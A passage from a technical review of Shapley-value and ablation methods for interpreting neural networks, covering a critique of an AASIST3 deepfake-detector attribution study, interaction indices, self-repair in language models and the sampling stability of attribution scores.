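| A12 | 7.91% | 8.6 | B1, 24.0% | Ineffective specialization |
| A17 | 14.27% | 8.7 | B1, 23.9% | Flawed specialization |
| A10 | 17.28% | 9.5 | B2, 22.8% | Ineffective specialization |
| A18 | 28.61% | 12.5 | B1, 24.2% | Flawed specialization |

Four attacks have a fifth label, ineffective specialization, that the definitions do not include. The 20% cutoff also separates attacks with nearly equal shares. A16 has a share of 19.8% and counts as consensus, while A19 has 20.1% and counts as specialization.

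Viakhirev and colleagues consider flawed specialization their most important finding. On their account, AASIST3 relies on a single branch for A17 and A18 and is confidently wrong. The totals suggest instead that the classifier may be identifying A18 correctly while the detector mistakes the same clips for genuine speech. The confidence score comes from the classifier. A18 has the second-largest total, behind only A09, so the classifier's inputs move its score strongly on both, even though A09 is the easiest attack for the detector and A18 the hardest. The A18 clips could leave a distinctive trace in the activations that the detector fails to use.

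The study also correlates the dominant share with the detector's error across the 13 attacks. The Pearson correlation, which measures a straight-line relationship, was 0.537, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance with 13 attacks. The Spearman correlation, which uses only the rank order, was 0.077, so ranking the attacks by dominant share is almost no help in predicting which ones the detector handles worst. Recalculating the correlations from the published shares and errors gives about 0.43 and 0.20 instead. Either pair is weak support for the idea that concentration on one branch explains success or failure.

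### Disagreements about the dominant branch

The study reports the dominant branch for each attack in several places, but inconsistently. Viakhirev and colleagues tested whether the penalty in the confidence score matters by replacing it with a quadratic penalty, an exponential penalty and no penalty. The branch rankings stayed close to those from the original formula, with rank correlations of 0.98, 0.96 and 0.91. A chart shows the leading branch under each version, but for the original formula it differs from the table of shares on seven of the 13 attacks (A07, A08, A12, A13, A15, A16 and A18).

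The study does not explain this. The penalty cannot be the cause, because the accompanying text lists B0 as the leader for A12, A13, A15, A16 and A18 whichever version is used. Without a penalty, the leader is the branch with the largest SHAP sum, and in the published sums that is B0 only for A18. The colours may have been mixed up, since the chart uses shades of blue for both B0 and B1, but that would not explain A15 and A16, where B2 leads in the table. The chart most likely comes from different SHAP values, perhaps from another training run of the classifier.

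The attack-by-attack discussion seems to use yet another set of values. There, B2's share for A09 is 25.5% instead of 22.9%, and GAT-S leads for A14 with 22.1%, although B2 leads in both the table and the chart. In the discussion of A11, GAT-T pushes against the correct answer, but its published sum is +1.00. Some of these differences could arise if one calculation averaged signed SHAP values and the other averaged their sizes, which would also explain why the confidence scores in the discussion are consistently lower. The dominant shares averaged by strategy do not fit the main table either, because they are about 18.8% for both kinds of consensus, below every dominant share in that table.

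The study's 95% confidence intervals reflect only the variation between clips, not the variation from retraining the classifier or changing the calculation. For the dominant shares, they extend at most 0.13 percentage points either way, and the gaps between the versions are many times larger.

The penalty also matters more than the high rank correlations suggest. By the published sums, removing it would change the leading branch for A11, A13, A18 and A19. Three of these are near ties, but for A18, the main example of flawed specialization, the sums are 2.60 for B0 and 2.51 for B1. So the branch that the detector supposedly trusts too much on A18 depends on how one counts disagreement among that branch's layers.

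### Keeping only the dominant branch

Viakhirev and colleagues made one test on the detector itself. For the three attacks with the highest errors, they kept the dominant branch, set the activations of all the other branches and modules to zero, and measured the error again:

| Attack | Branch kept | Error of the full detector | Error with one branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| A17 | B1 | 14.26% | 66.81% |
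| A10 | B2 | 17.31% | 67.55% |
| A18 | B0 | 28.63% | 63.34% |

They conclude that their shares measure relative reliance within the complete network, and that no dominant branch is a complete detector by itself. The second conclusion is right. But an equal error rate above 50% is worse than guessing, and means the detector tended to score fakes as more genuine than real speech. Losing useful information would only move the error towards 50%, so the zeros themselves probably distorted the result.

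Two features of the design make this likely. GAT-S and GAT-T supply the input to the branches, so if the researchers also set those modules to zero, the remaining branch received almost nothing from the clip. The way the branches merge may also matter. *AASIST* (Jung, Heo and colleagues, 2021), which describes the detector on which AASIST3 builds, combined two branches by taking the larger of their values at each position, so a zero from a removed branch overrides any negative value from the kept one. For example, if the kept branch outputs −2 and the removed ones would have output −3, the merged value should be −2, but with zeros in their place it is 0.

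Even a clean version of this test could not confirm the shares, because it does not compare the dominant branch with the others. That would require keeping or removing each branch in turn. The test also covers only attacks that the detector handles badly. One could easily check the claim that B2 is the expert on A09 by removing each branch separately and seeing whether the error rises furthest above 0.05% without B2. For A18, the researchers kept B0, although B1 has the largest share in their table.

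### A correlational method and causal language

Viakhirev and colleagues state that their method is correlational. They describe the strategies they report as patterns in the attributions, "without attributing mechanistic causality" to neurons, attention heads or other parts. They also limit their findings to the trained copy they analysed.

Much of the rest of the study makes stronger claims. It says that the model "confidently relies on Branch B1" for A17 and delegates the decision for A18 to B0. It concludes that the architecture has a significant vulnerability and that an adversary who targeted B2 would probably get past the whole system on A09, and it recommends a mechanism to check a confident branch against the others. All of this requires the verdict to depend on the branch in question, which the shares do not measure. Delegation is also a misleading word, because AASIST3 passes every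 clip through all four branches and has no router of the kind found in a mixture-of-experts model.

The weights they studied may matter as much as the architecture. They link to a model on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to its description there, Hugging Face's *AASIST3*, these weights did not produce the results in the 2024 paper, and their equal error rate on this benchmark is 9.44%. Jung and colleagues' older, much smaller detector had average errors of 1.06% on A10, 1.52% on A17 and 3.40% on A18. High errors in one trained copy are weak evidence of a flaw in the architecture, though this does not prove that the newer design is sound.

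### Information that is present and information that is used

Training a classifier, known as a probe, on activations is an old technique in neural network research. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, explains that high accuracy shows that a property can be read from the activations, but not that the network uses it, since the property may be left over from earlier processing. Low accuracy does not prove that the property is absent, because the probe may be too simple to find it.

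A probe can also succeed by reading something other than the property it is meant to detect. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe that identifies the grammatical category of a word with 85% accuracy. The probe may be recognising individual words, which would usually be enough to get the category right because most words belong to the same category wherever they appear. The same could happen with the eigenvalues of AASIST3. They grow with the size of the activations, so if one attack produced louder clips than another, and loudness made the activations larger, the classifier could tell the two apart by loudness.

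Researchers can measure the gap between the information a model's activations contain and the information the model uses. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained an image model that counted the objects in simple pictures with perfect accuracy. The model divides a picture into patches, represents each as a token, and uses a separate summary token for its answer. At each of the 12 layers, they trained probes to read the total count from a single token. They also used activation patching, replacing the activations of single tokens with those from other pictures.

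In the last layers, probes could read the count from a single object's token with more than 90% accuracy, but replacing that token's activation did not change the answer. In the middle layers, probes could barely read the count from such tokens, yet copying one from a picture with two objects into a picture with one changed the answer from 1 to 2. Probes could read the count from the summary token by the middle layers, but replacing it changed the answer only in the last ones. For the object tokens, ranking layers by probe accuracy would therefore put them in the wrong order for their effect on the answer.

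Huang and Chang's preliminary explanation is that attention may collect partial information from the object tokens in the middle layers and write it to the summary token. By the time the full count has spread to the object tokens, the model no longer reads it from there. Similarly, a branch that feeds into a common output might carry a clear trace of the attack that the merging step ignores.

Other researchers have found similar gaps in larger models. According to *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), a probe for the difference between visual and textual representations was perfectly accurate at all 32 layers of Chameleon-7B, a model that handles both images and text. But the causal effect was concentrated around layer 5, which the probe's accuracy could not identify. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) ranks the features of a sparse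 autoencoder by their weight in a probe and by how sensitive the model's output is to them. Many features that the probe weighted heavily had little influence on the model's behaviour, although a smaller set mattered for both.

The closest evidence for AASIST3 comes from its predecessor, AASIST. *Watching the wrong thing*, a 2026 audit of AASIST and a related detector, trained probes that distinguished genuine from fake speech with 98.8% to 99.8% accuracy. A probe's weights define a direction in activation space along which the probe becomes more certain that a clip is fake. In AASIST's spectral attention module, pushing a genuine clip's activations along this direction left the detector's probability that the clip was genuine unchanged at 0.997. An equal push along the difference between the average activations of fake and genuine clips reduced it to 0.033, and a push in a random direction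 left it at 0.999.

At most of the other sites where the test was valid, the probe's direction did change the verdict, but it took about twice as large a push. The audit's explanation is that a probe adjusts for correlations between activations to separate the classes as well as possible, which can turn its direction away from the one that the later layers use. SHAP values for the probe would have inherited this problem, because they explain how the probe weighs its inputs. These probes were at least trained on the question that the detector answers. Because the classifier in the AASIST3 study answers a different question, there is less reason to expect it to use the activations as the detector does.

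### What would show that a branch is used

The AASIST3 study can support claims about where information specific to an attack is readable. If its classifier identifies attacks accurately on clips outside its training data, the spread of activations in these 14 components differs between attacks, and the SHAP values indicate which components contributed most to the classifier's predictions. This could help identify which program produced a fake, and it can suggest which branches to examine first. A small share is weaker evidence than a large one, because the relevant information may lie in the directions or means that the first step discarded.

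If the classifier were trained to predict the detector's own score for each clip instead of the type of attack, its SHAP values would show which activations go along with a verdict of "fake". This would be closer to the question, but the values would still be correlational. A branch can vary with the verdict without influencing it, for instance because both respond to the same change in GAT-S.

Showing that the detector uses a branch requires changing that branch and observing the detector's own output, as patching experiments on related speech detectors have done. For AASIST3, one could calculate the Shapley values that the study's language implies. The players could be the four branches, with the two attention modules left intact, and the payoff could be the detector's accuracy on one attack. With only 16 coalitions and 71,237 clips in the evaluation set, exact values for every attack would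 take about 1.1 million runs of the detector for each removal rule, far fewer than Ghorbani and Zou needed for their image classifier.

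## What one number per component leaves out

A network with n components has 2ⁿ coalitions, each with its own payoff, and a Shapley calculation reduces these payoffs to n scores. For ten components, 1,024 payoffs become ten scores. Networks that work in very different ways can therefore have the same scores, even with only two components.

Suppose the payoff is 1 when components A and B are both intact and 0 when both are missing. At least three kinds of network fit this description. A and B may be duplicates, so that either alone gives a payoff of 1. They may form a chain, in which B processes A's output and either alone gives a payoff of 0. Or they may be independent, each adding 1/2 to the payoff whether or not the other is intact. The last column of the table gives the interaction, v(AB) − v(A) − v(B) + v(none).

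| Network | v(A) | v(B) | Shapley values of A and B | Single removal of A and B | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicates | 1 | 1 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 0 and 0 | −1 |
| Chain | 0 | 0 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1 and 1 | +1 |
| Independent halves | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 0 |

In these games A's Shapley value is 1/2 + (v(A) − v(B))/2, so it depends only on the difference between the payoffs the two components produce alone. That isn't enough to predict the effect of deleting A, which leaves the payoff unchanged in the first network, reduces it to zero in the second and halves it in the third. Removing one component at a time does distinguish the three cases, but it makes both duplicates look unimportant, even though deleting both would destroy the network's performance.

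### Dividends and interaction indices

Harsanyi dividends, named after the economist John Harsanyi, extend the interaction to groups of any size. The dividend of a group T is the part of its payoff that no smaller group inside it accounts for:

$$d(T)=\sum_{R\subseteq T}(-1)^{|T|-|R|}\,v(R),\qquad \phi_i=\sum_{T\ni i}\frac{d(T)}{|T|}.$$

In the company with three employees, the dividends are 10 for employee 1, 20 for employee 2 and 20 for the pair. The second formula loses information because it divides each group's dividend equally among its members. For example, a duplicate gets 1 for itself plus half of a pair dividend of −1, and a link in a chain gets 0 for itself plus half of a pair dividend of +1, so both score 1/2.

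The dividends together determine every payoff, but there are as many of them as there are non-empty coalitions, so they help only if most are close to zero. Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues (2005), in *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments*, calculated them for five genes that help yeast survive ultraviolet light. They had measurements for 21 of the 32 combinations of disabled genes and predicted the others by regression. After they discarded the small dividends, six groups of genes remained, all of which included RAD18. These six dividends give Shapley values of about 0.43 for RAD18 and 0.25, 0.19 and 0.14 for three other genes. The four scores rank the genes sensibly, but they do not show that the other three contribute nothing without RAD18.

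A negative interaction between two components does not necessarily mean that they duplicate each other. Kaufman and colleagues also analysed experiments on smell and taste in a nematode, in which researchers had destroyed pairs of neurons with a laser. One pair, ASE, guides the worm towards food, and another, ASH, helps it avoid toxins. Each pair contributed less when the other was intact, probably because they have opposite effects on the worm's behaviour.

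In a larger network, the interaction between two components also depends on which others are present. The Shapley interaction index, which Grabisch and Roubens defined in 1999, averages it over coalitions of the rest:

$$I_{ij}=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\big[v(S\cup\{i,j\})-v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S\cup\{j\})+v(S)\big].$$

In later versions, such as the Shapley-Taylor index and Faith-Shap, the scores of all components and groups up to a chosen size add up to the total payoff.

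An interaction index for pairs still averages over larger groups. Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, use a function of three binary inputs that returns 1 if an odd number of them are 1. If any input is missing, the average output is 1/2 whatever the other two are, so only the group of three has an interaction. The Shapley interaction index nevertheless gives every pair a value of 1/4 or −1/4, depending on the input. They report that Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap give the pairs zero. That is true if the indices are calculated for groups of up to three, because the group of three then gets the whole effect. If they are calculated only up to pairs, Shapley-Taylor also spreads the effect over the pairs, giving each 1/6 or −1/6.

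Aghilar and colleagues propose three numbers per component instead of one, all computed from its marginal contributions to every coalition. Uniqueness is the smallest contribution, redundancy is what the component contributes alone minus the smallest, and synergy is the largest minus what it contributes alone. For A, uniqueness, redundancy and synergy are 0, 1 and 0 in the network of duplicates, 0, 0 and 1 in the chain, and 1/2, 0 and 0 in the network of independent halves. The researchers ran every coalition of ten players in GPT-2 small's circuit for sentences like the one about Mary and John, and separated heads that back each other up from pairs that work jointly. In larger networks one has to sample coalitions, and the estimated uniqueness is too high whenever the sample omits the coalition where the component contributes least. A minimum or maximum also depends on a single coalition,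 where the activations may be very unnatural.

The payoff's scale also matters. *Between Hi-Fi and MMI* (2026), an information-theoretic paper, notes that two sources can interact on the probability scale but not on the log-odds scale, and even treats an AND gate as a limiting case without interaction. Suppose two heads each add 2 to the log-odds of the right answer. On a hard question that starts at −4, the probability goes from 0.02 with neither head to 0.12 with one and 0.50 with both, an interaction of +0.28. On an easy question that starts at 0, it goes from 0.50 to 0.88 to 0.98, an interaction of −0.28. The same heads look like a chain on the hard question and like duplicates on the easy one, although their effects on the log-odds add in both cases.

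### Searching for interactions in large networks

GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three, and the 17,216 filters that Ghorbani and Zou scored form about 148 million pairs. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reports that SHAP-IQ, a general framework for estimating interaction indices, does not scale past about 20 players.

Two newer methods avoid listing all the groups. *SPEX* (2025) assumes that only a few interactions are large and finds them with techniques from the theory of error-correcting codes. It handles more than 1,000 input features. With 100 features, it needs about 20,000 runs of the model to find interactions among up to five of them. It can fail if many interactions are large.

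ProxySPEX needs about a tenth as many runs because it also assumes that a large interaction usually comes with large interactions among its subsets. Butler and colleagues checked this on 20 inputs from each of two tasks. For the largest interactions, on average more than 80% of the subsets formed by dropping one player were also among the largest. ProxySPEX removes random sets of players, trains boosted decision trees to predict the resulting outputs, and extracts the interactions from the trees. Formulas then convert these interactions into Shapley values and the various indices. The trees are a surrogate model, but unlike the classifier in the AASIST3 study, they are trained on runs with players actually removed.

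Butler and colleagues applied ProxySPEX to attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, taking three neighbouring layers at a time. The payoff was accuracy on high-school history questions, with removed heads set to zero. When they used the fitted interactions to choose which heads to keep, the pruned models were more accurate than when they used a linear model with one number per head or took the best of 5,000 random choices. Interactions accounted for more of the effect in deeper layers, especially interactions between heads in the same layer. Some of the interaction may come from using accuracy as the payoff, since accuracy changes only when an answer switches between right and wrong.

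Butler and colleagues confirm in simulations that the trees do badly on functions like the three-input one above, where the large group has an interaction and its subsets have none. They also weight all coalitions equally when they measure fit, and in a game with 96 heads nearly all coalitions have roughly half the heads missing. A good fit is therefore limited evidence about how the network behaves with only two or three heads removed.

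### Layers that compensate for a missing part

Trained networks contain much redundancy. In Mixtral's early layers, for example, Dixit and colleagues could remove seven of the eight experts without a significant loss. In language models, removing one part also changes what the others do.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied this in a model with 7 billion parameters, using 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on other prompts and measured how much each later layer then added to the score of the model's preferred answer. A later attention layer often added more than before. Late feed-forward blocks, which normally push the preferred answer down, did so less. When the replaced layer was in the middle of the network, these changes restored about 70% of the lost score. The model was trained without dropout, which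 switches off random parts during training, so dropout cannot explain this.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same repair after removing single heads, on ordinary training text and in several families of models. The repair was partial and varied greatly between tokens, and sometimes the score ended up higher than before the removal. Part of the repair, which they estimated very roughly at 30% of a head's direct effect, came from normalisation. The model divides its running sum by a measure of the sum's size before computing the final scores. Removing a head usually makes the sum smaller, so everything else in it counts for more.

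They also describe "anti-erasure". Suppose head A adds 1 to the answer's score and a later neuron B responds by subtracting 0.7, for a total of 0.3. Removing A lowers the score by only 0.3, because B's subtraction disappears too. In the corresponding game, v(A) = 1, v(B) = 0 and v(AB) = 0.3, so the interaction is −0.7. Duplicates also have a negative interaction, but B, unlike a duplicate, cannot do A's job. The Shapley values are 0.65 for A and −0.35 for B, so in this case they help distinguish a duplicate from a component that opposes A.

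Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that self-repair has a single explanation, which Rushing and Nanda had doubted, and that its name is misleading. They used four instruction-tuned models that judged statements true or false. In each, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the effect on the verdict. They turned these neurons' signal down in steps, from its normal strength through zero to the value for the opposite verdict, instead of simply removing it, and measured the contribution of later units.

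Most of these units' contributions changed linearly with the strength of the signal. Of the 81 units that could be tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those contributed more as the signal weakened. One neuron in Gemma 2 lowered the verdict's margin by 2.1 when the signal was at full strength and raised it by 3.9 when the signal was reversed. Lines fitted at three strengths also predicted the contributions at strengths in between fairly well. The contribution of a backup that acts only after a failure should stay flat until the signal weakens past some threshold, so Ahmad and colleagues conclude that these units are counterweights, which respond to the signal in the same way when the model is intact. In the GPT-2 small circuit, all seven heads that fitted the rule were also counterweights.

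The main evidence comes from one task with a one-word answer, and the linear relationship holds only within the normal range of activations. Still, the evidence suggests that the amount of apparent repair depends on the removal rule, because replacing a signal with zero or its average reduces it by a different amount on each prompt. Whether a unit switches on or responds steadily makes little difference to a Shapley calculation, because the payoffs contain the interaction either way.

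Some functions seem to have no backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) located the connections that four models use to tell living things from objects, removed them, and ran the same search again. It found no strong, compact replacement in any model, though the search could have missed a more widely spread one. Rushing and Nanda similarly had the impression that some basic heads, such as those that attend to the previous token, have no backup.

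### Which component did the work

GPT-2 small's Name Mover heads, which copy the right name into the answer, illustrate how much removing a single component can miss. The model normally scores the right name 2.57 higher than the wrong one. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, removing three Name Movers together reduced this margin only to 2.29, as the direct contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the separate effects would suggest. *Conditional Co-Ablation* also proves that measurements of single components in the intact model cannot always distinguish a dormant backup from a component that does nothing.

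A Shapley calculation can tell them apart, because it includes coalitions in which the main component is missing and the backup takes over. But it credits both the main component and the backup. Suppose A does a job and B produces nothing unless A is missing, in which case B does the job equally well. The payoffs are 1 for A alone, 1 for B alone and 1 for both, as for duplicates, so each gets 1/2. Symmetry requires this, since the payoffs don't depend on which component was active in the intact network. The effect grows with more backups. If any one of the three Name Movers and eight backups could do the whole job, each would get 1/11, and the three heads that normally do it would together get 27% of the credit.

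McGrath and colleagues ask whether the responsible component is the one that has the effect in the intact network or the one that compensates when the first is removed. Shapley's rule splits the credit between them without settling the question. This is reasonable for finding which parts *could* support a behaviour, but misleading for finding which parts produced a particular answer. Finding the latter requires looking at the activations and direct effects in the intact run.

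*Conditional Co-Ablation* separates the two questions by finding which heads matter more once a chosen set is missing. It measures the effect of removing each head with the Name Movers present and again with them absent, then ranks heads by the increase. The change in a head's effect equals the sum of the dividends, over groups of every size, that link it to the Name Movers. This takes 284 evaluations for 141 candidate heads, fewer than testing all pairs, but requires already knowing the main heads.

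A Shapley value averages a component's effect over many cases, from removing it when all the others are present to adding it when all the others are missing. When the effects in these two extreme cases differ greatly, the average describes neither well. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, made a similar comparison with activation patching. They ranked the heads of GPT-2 small in two ways, by replacing a head's activation in a run on the original prompt and by restoring it in a run on an altered prompt. When the two prompts differed by one word, such as a singular for a plural, the rankings had a correlation of 0.996. For the task with names, the correlation was 0.51 when the altered prompts used different names, and only 0.15 in GPT-2 medium.

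Replacing all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on the task with names lowered the margin by 3.68, less than replacing only the 26 heads of the known circuit did. With those 26 already replaced, replacing the other 118 raised the margin, so at least some of them contribute negatively once the circuit is gone.

### Synergy in attention patterns

*A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads* (Bouchaffra, 2026) applies Harsanyi dividends to heads without removing any of them. The study ran 500 school math problems through BERT, GPT-2 and TinyLlama and recorded which tokens each head attended to most. The payoff of a coalition is the joint entropy of its heads' records, a measure of how much they vary across problems. It ranges from 0, if the records never change, to ln 500 ≈ 6.215, if no two problems give the same combined record.

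The interaction of a pair is then its mutual information, or how much one head's pattern reveals about the other's. In the first layer of BERT, this was about 6.215 for almost every pair, which Bouchaffra reads as high redundancy. But 6.215 is the maximum for 500 problems, and any two heads reach it if each has a different pattern on every problem. If each problem had a unique serial number and a unique random password, the numbers and passwords would have the same mutual information, because either one identifies the problem.

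The same weakness affects the study's main finding that groups of three heads always have negative values and are therefore redundant. If two heads have a different pattern on every problem, the value for a group of three must be minus the entropy of the third head. GPT-2's first three heads have a value of about −5.4. One of them has a lower entropy than the others, and the pair values in that layer start at about 5.4, so the ceiling alone would explain the result.

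The importance score, which Bouchaffra presents as a Shapley value cut off after pairs, also contains an error. It adds half of each pair's mutual information to a head's own entropy instead of subtracting it. Suppose two heads always have the same pattern, with an entropy of 2. Their joint entropy is 2, so each should get 1, but the printed formula gives each 3. Correcting the sign is not enough if many heads overlap. Three identical heads should get 2/3 each, but the corrected formula gives them 0 because it omits the term for all three together.

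Even a correct calculation would describe the heads' attention patterns, not their effect on the output. A head that always attends to the first token would have an entropy of 0, even if later layers depended on it heavily. Only a pruning experiment on GPT-2 connects the scores to the model's performance. Removing the 20% of heads with the lowest scores raised perplexity on the math problems from 28.4 to 33.4, compared with about 38.0 for random heads. At pruning rates up to about 12%, random removal sometimes did better. The scores therefore give some indication of which heads GPT-2 can do without, but this is weak evidence about synergy, since ranking heads by their own entropy might have worked as well. Testing whether three heads are redundant would require removing them separately and together and comparing the changes in perplexity.

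## How stable the scores are

The players, payoff function, removal rule and test inputs define a game, and each component has one exact Shapley value in that game. Published scores still differ between runs and between studies. Some differences arise because researchers estimate the value from a sample of coalitions. Others arise because the game has changed, for instance through different test questions or a retrained network, or because researchers summarised the same scores differently. More computation removes only some of these differences.

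### Sampling error

If a component's marginal contributions have a standard deviation of σ from one random ordering to the next, its estimated score, the average over m orderings, has a variance of σ²/m. Its standard error, the typical distance from the true value, is therefore

$$\mathrm{SE}=\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{m}},$$

and a 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either way.

Dixit and colleagues scored the 256 experts of Mixtral with 1,000 orderings. If σ is 0.05, the standard error is 0.0016 and the interval is about ±0.003. The intact model had an average accuracy of 0.878. If accuracy is near zero without any experts, the average score is 0.878/256, or about 0.0034, so the margin of error is almost as large as the average score.

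The assumed spread is high but possible. If accuracy fell from 0.878 to zero in a single step, at a random expert in each ordering, σ would be 0.055. If it fell in 20 equal steps, σ would be about 0.012 and the interval ±0.0007, about a fifth of the average score. Under either assumption, an expert with a score many times the average stands out, but the order of the experts in the middle is uncertain. With σ at 0.05, two experts whose true scores differ by 0.001 would come out in the wrong order about a third of the time. Ten times as many orderings would reduce this to about 8%, but would take about three months, since the original run took nearly nine days.

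Confidence intervals calculated from the spread between orderings reflect sampling error, which shrinks as more orderings are used. About 13 of 256 valid 95% intervals will still miss the true score. The intervals also don't reflect errors that every ordering shares. For example, Ghorbani and Zou count the remaining contributions in an ordering as zero once the network's accuracy has collapsed. More orderings don't correct any error this causes, so the interval narrows around a slightly wrong value.

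KernelSHAP has the same problem in another form, because it fits a regression to a random sample of coalitions. In *Shaping Up SHAP*, Kelodjou, Rozé and colleagues (2023) ran it 20 times on one item from a dataset of dry beans and kept the four most important features each time. The lists differed, scoring 0.74 on the Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared features by the number of distinct features across the lists and gives 1 when the lists are identical. The 0.74 must be some kind of average, because the printed formula, applied once to lists of four, can give 1 or 0.6 but nothing in between.

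Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, explained one prediction 250 times and found that almost all of the error was random variation rather than bias. The variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of coalitions sampled. They propose estimating it from several smaller independent runs and stopping when the largest standard deviation is below, say, 1% of the gap between the highest and lowest scores. They also evaluate each sampled coalition together with its complement, the coalition of all the players it leaves out. This reduced the number of samples needed by a factor of nine on average.

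The stopping rule suits users who want to identify the highest-scoring components. If the top expert in Mixtral scored 0.15 and the lowest scored 0, the calculation could stop at a standard deviation of 0.0015, which would leave the middle ranks as uncertain as before. Error bars for KernelSHAP also need checking. *Stabilizing Estimates of Shapley Values with Control Variates* (2023) reports that one formula in use accounts for noise in the payoffs but not for the random choice of coalitions. It also reports that scaling up from smaller runs occasionally produced badly wrong estimates.

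Kelodjou and colleagues removed the randomness by evaluating coalitions in a fixed order. They start with every coalition that has one feature present or one missing, then take every coalition with two present or two missing, and so on for as long as the budget allows. Repeated runs then agree perfectly, but the results can still be wrong. The researchers compared scores computed from only the first group with exact SHAP values. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than giving every feature the same score, the average was 0.98 or more for three models of house prices but only 0.02 for one model of credit-card defaults. The first group shows what a feature does alone and what its removal does to the full set, so the scores miss effects that appear only when about half of the features are present.

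### Better estimators

Newer methods get more accuracy from the same number of evaluations. *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (Musco and Witter, 2024) changes which coalitions KernelSHAP samples. KernelSHAP favours very small and very large coalitions, whereas the new version, Leverage SHAP, picks a size uniformly at random and then a random coalition of that size. It had about half the error of the optimised KernelSHAP in the SHAP library. Its advantage was largest when there were few evaluations relative to the number of players or when the payoffs were noisy, and both conditions are common in component games. The method also has an accuracy guarantee that requires the number of evaluations to grow only slightly faster than the number of players. The guarantee concerns how well the regression fits, and the bound on the error in the scores follows from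 that.

Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, combine regression with sampling:

1. Evaluate a sample of coalitions and fit a simple model f, such as a set of decision trees, to their payoffs v.
2. Calculate the Shapley values of f exactly, which is fast for trees.
3. Estimate the Shapley values of the remainder, v − f, by sampling, and add them.

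The last step is valid because Shapley values are additive and the game v is the sum of f and v − f. The better f fits, the smaller the remainder and the sampling error. To avoid bias, the method fits f on some coalitions and calculates the correction on others. Its error was up to 11 times lower than that of sampling orderings, 6.5 times lower than KernelSHAP's and 3.4 times lower than Leverage SHAP's. With few evaluations, however, the version with trees did worse than KernelSHAP because the trees had too little data. ProxySPEX, the method for finding interactions among attention heads, also fits trees to payoffs but makes no such correction, so some error may remain however many coalitions it evaluates.

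These tests used input features as players. If the players were network components, the gain would depend on how well a simple model can predict the altered network's behaviour. A network that fails abruptly after a few components are removed would be harder to fit than one that declines steadily. Stiller and colleagues already use the method as the standard for checking their faster explainer for physical models.

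### Background data and test questions

A payoff is usually an average over a sample of data, which adds a second source of error. In SHAP, this sample is the background data. Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *An empirical study of the effect of background data size*, trained a small network on hospital records to predict whether intensive-care patients would die. For each background size they tested, from 100 to 1,000 patients, they drew 100 random backgrounds and recalculated the scores for more than 13,000 other patients each time.

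Larger backgrounds gave steadier scores. For the patient's age, the variance between draws fell from 153 to 11 as the background grew from 100 to 1,000 patients, slightly more than the tenfold drop expected from averaging. The order of the variables settled more slowly. When Yuan and colleagues divided each ranking into quarters, the membership of the quarters was fairly stable, with an average Jaccard index of 0.87 for backgrounds of 100 patients and 0.92 for 1,000. But a stricter measure, which compares neighbouring pairs and equals 1 only when the order matches exactly, rose only from 0.43 to 0.64. The top and bottom quarters were more stable than the two middle quarters.

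The error from sampling the background data shrinks as the sample grows, and researchers can estimate its size by repeating the calculation with fresh draws. Intervals based on one fixed background omit it. A larger sample does not help if it represents the wrong population. *Balanced background and explanation data are needed in explaining deep learning models* (2022) points out that when one class dominates the background, the base value is much lower for cases from the minority class, which probably inflates their SHAP values. Suppose the average prediction is 0.09 for an ordinary background of patients and 0.25 for one with equal numbers of deaths and survivors. The SHAP values for a patient with a predicted risk of 0.60 then sum to 0.51 with the first background and 0.35 with the second.

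A component's score also depends on the choice of test questions. Dixit and colleagues measured how well Mixtral names capitals, using the same 30 countries for every coalition. A million orderings would give a nearly exact score for those 30 countries, but that score could still be far from the one for all countries. Because accuracy is an average over questions, additivity makes the score an average of 30 scores, one per country, and their spread gives its standard error. If an expert scores 0.3 on three countries and 0 on the other 27, its average is 0.03 with an interval of about ±0.03, so the evidence that it matters in general is weak.

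Ghorbani and Zou avoid most of this problem by evaluating each altered network on a new random batch of images. Differences between batches then add to the spread between orderings, so the usual interval accounts for them, and averaging over more orderings reduces their effect on the scores.

### Different prompts

A larger test set doesn't help if the component does different things on different kinds of input. The best measurements of this come from circuit discovery, in which researchers score the connections between a model's components and keep the highest-scoring ones as the circuit for a task. These scores are patching effects or estimates of them, not Shapley values, but a Shapley calculation also averages over prompts and often ends with a list of top components.

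In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) measured the exact effect of patching each connection in GPT-2 small, one prompt at a time. The effects had a standard deviation of about half their mean. Gradient estimates of the same effects varied much more, often with a standard deviation larger than the mean. Averaging over 400 prompts would reduce a standard deviation as large as the mean to a standard error of 5% of the mean.

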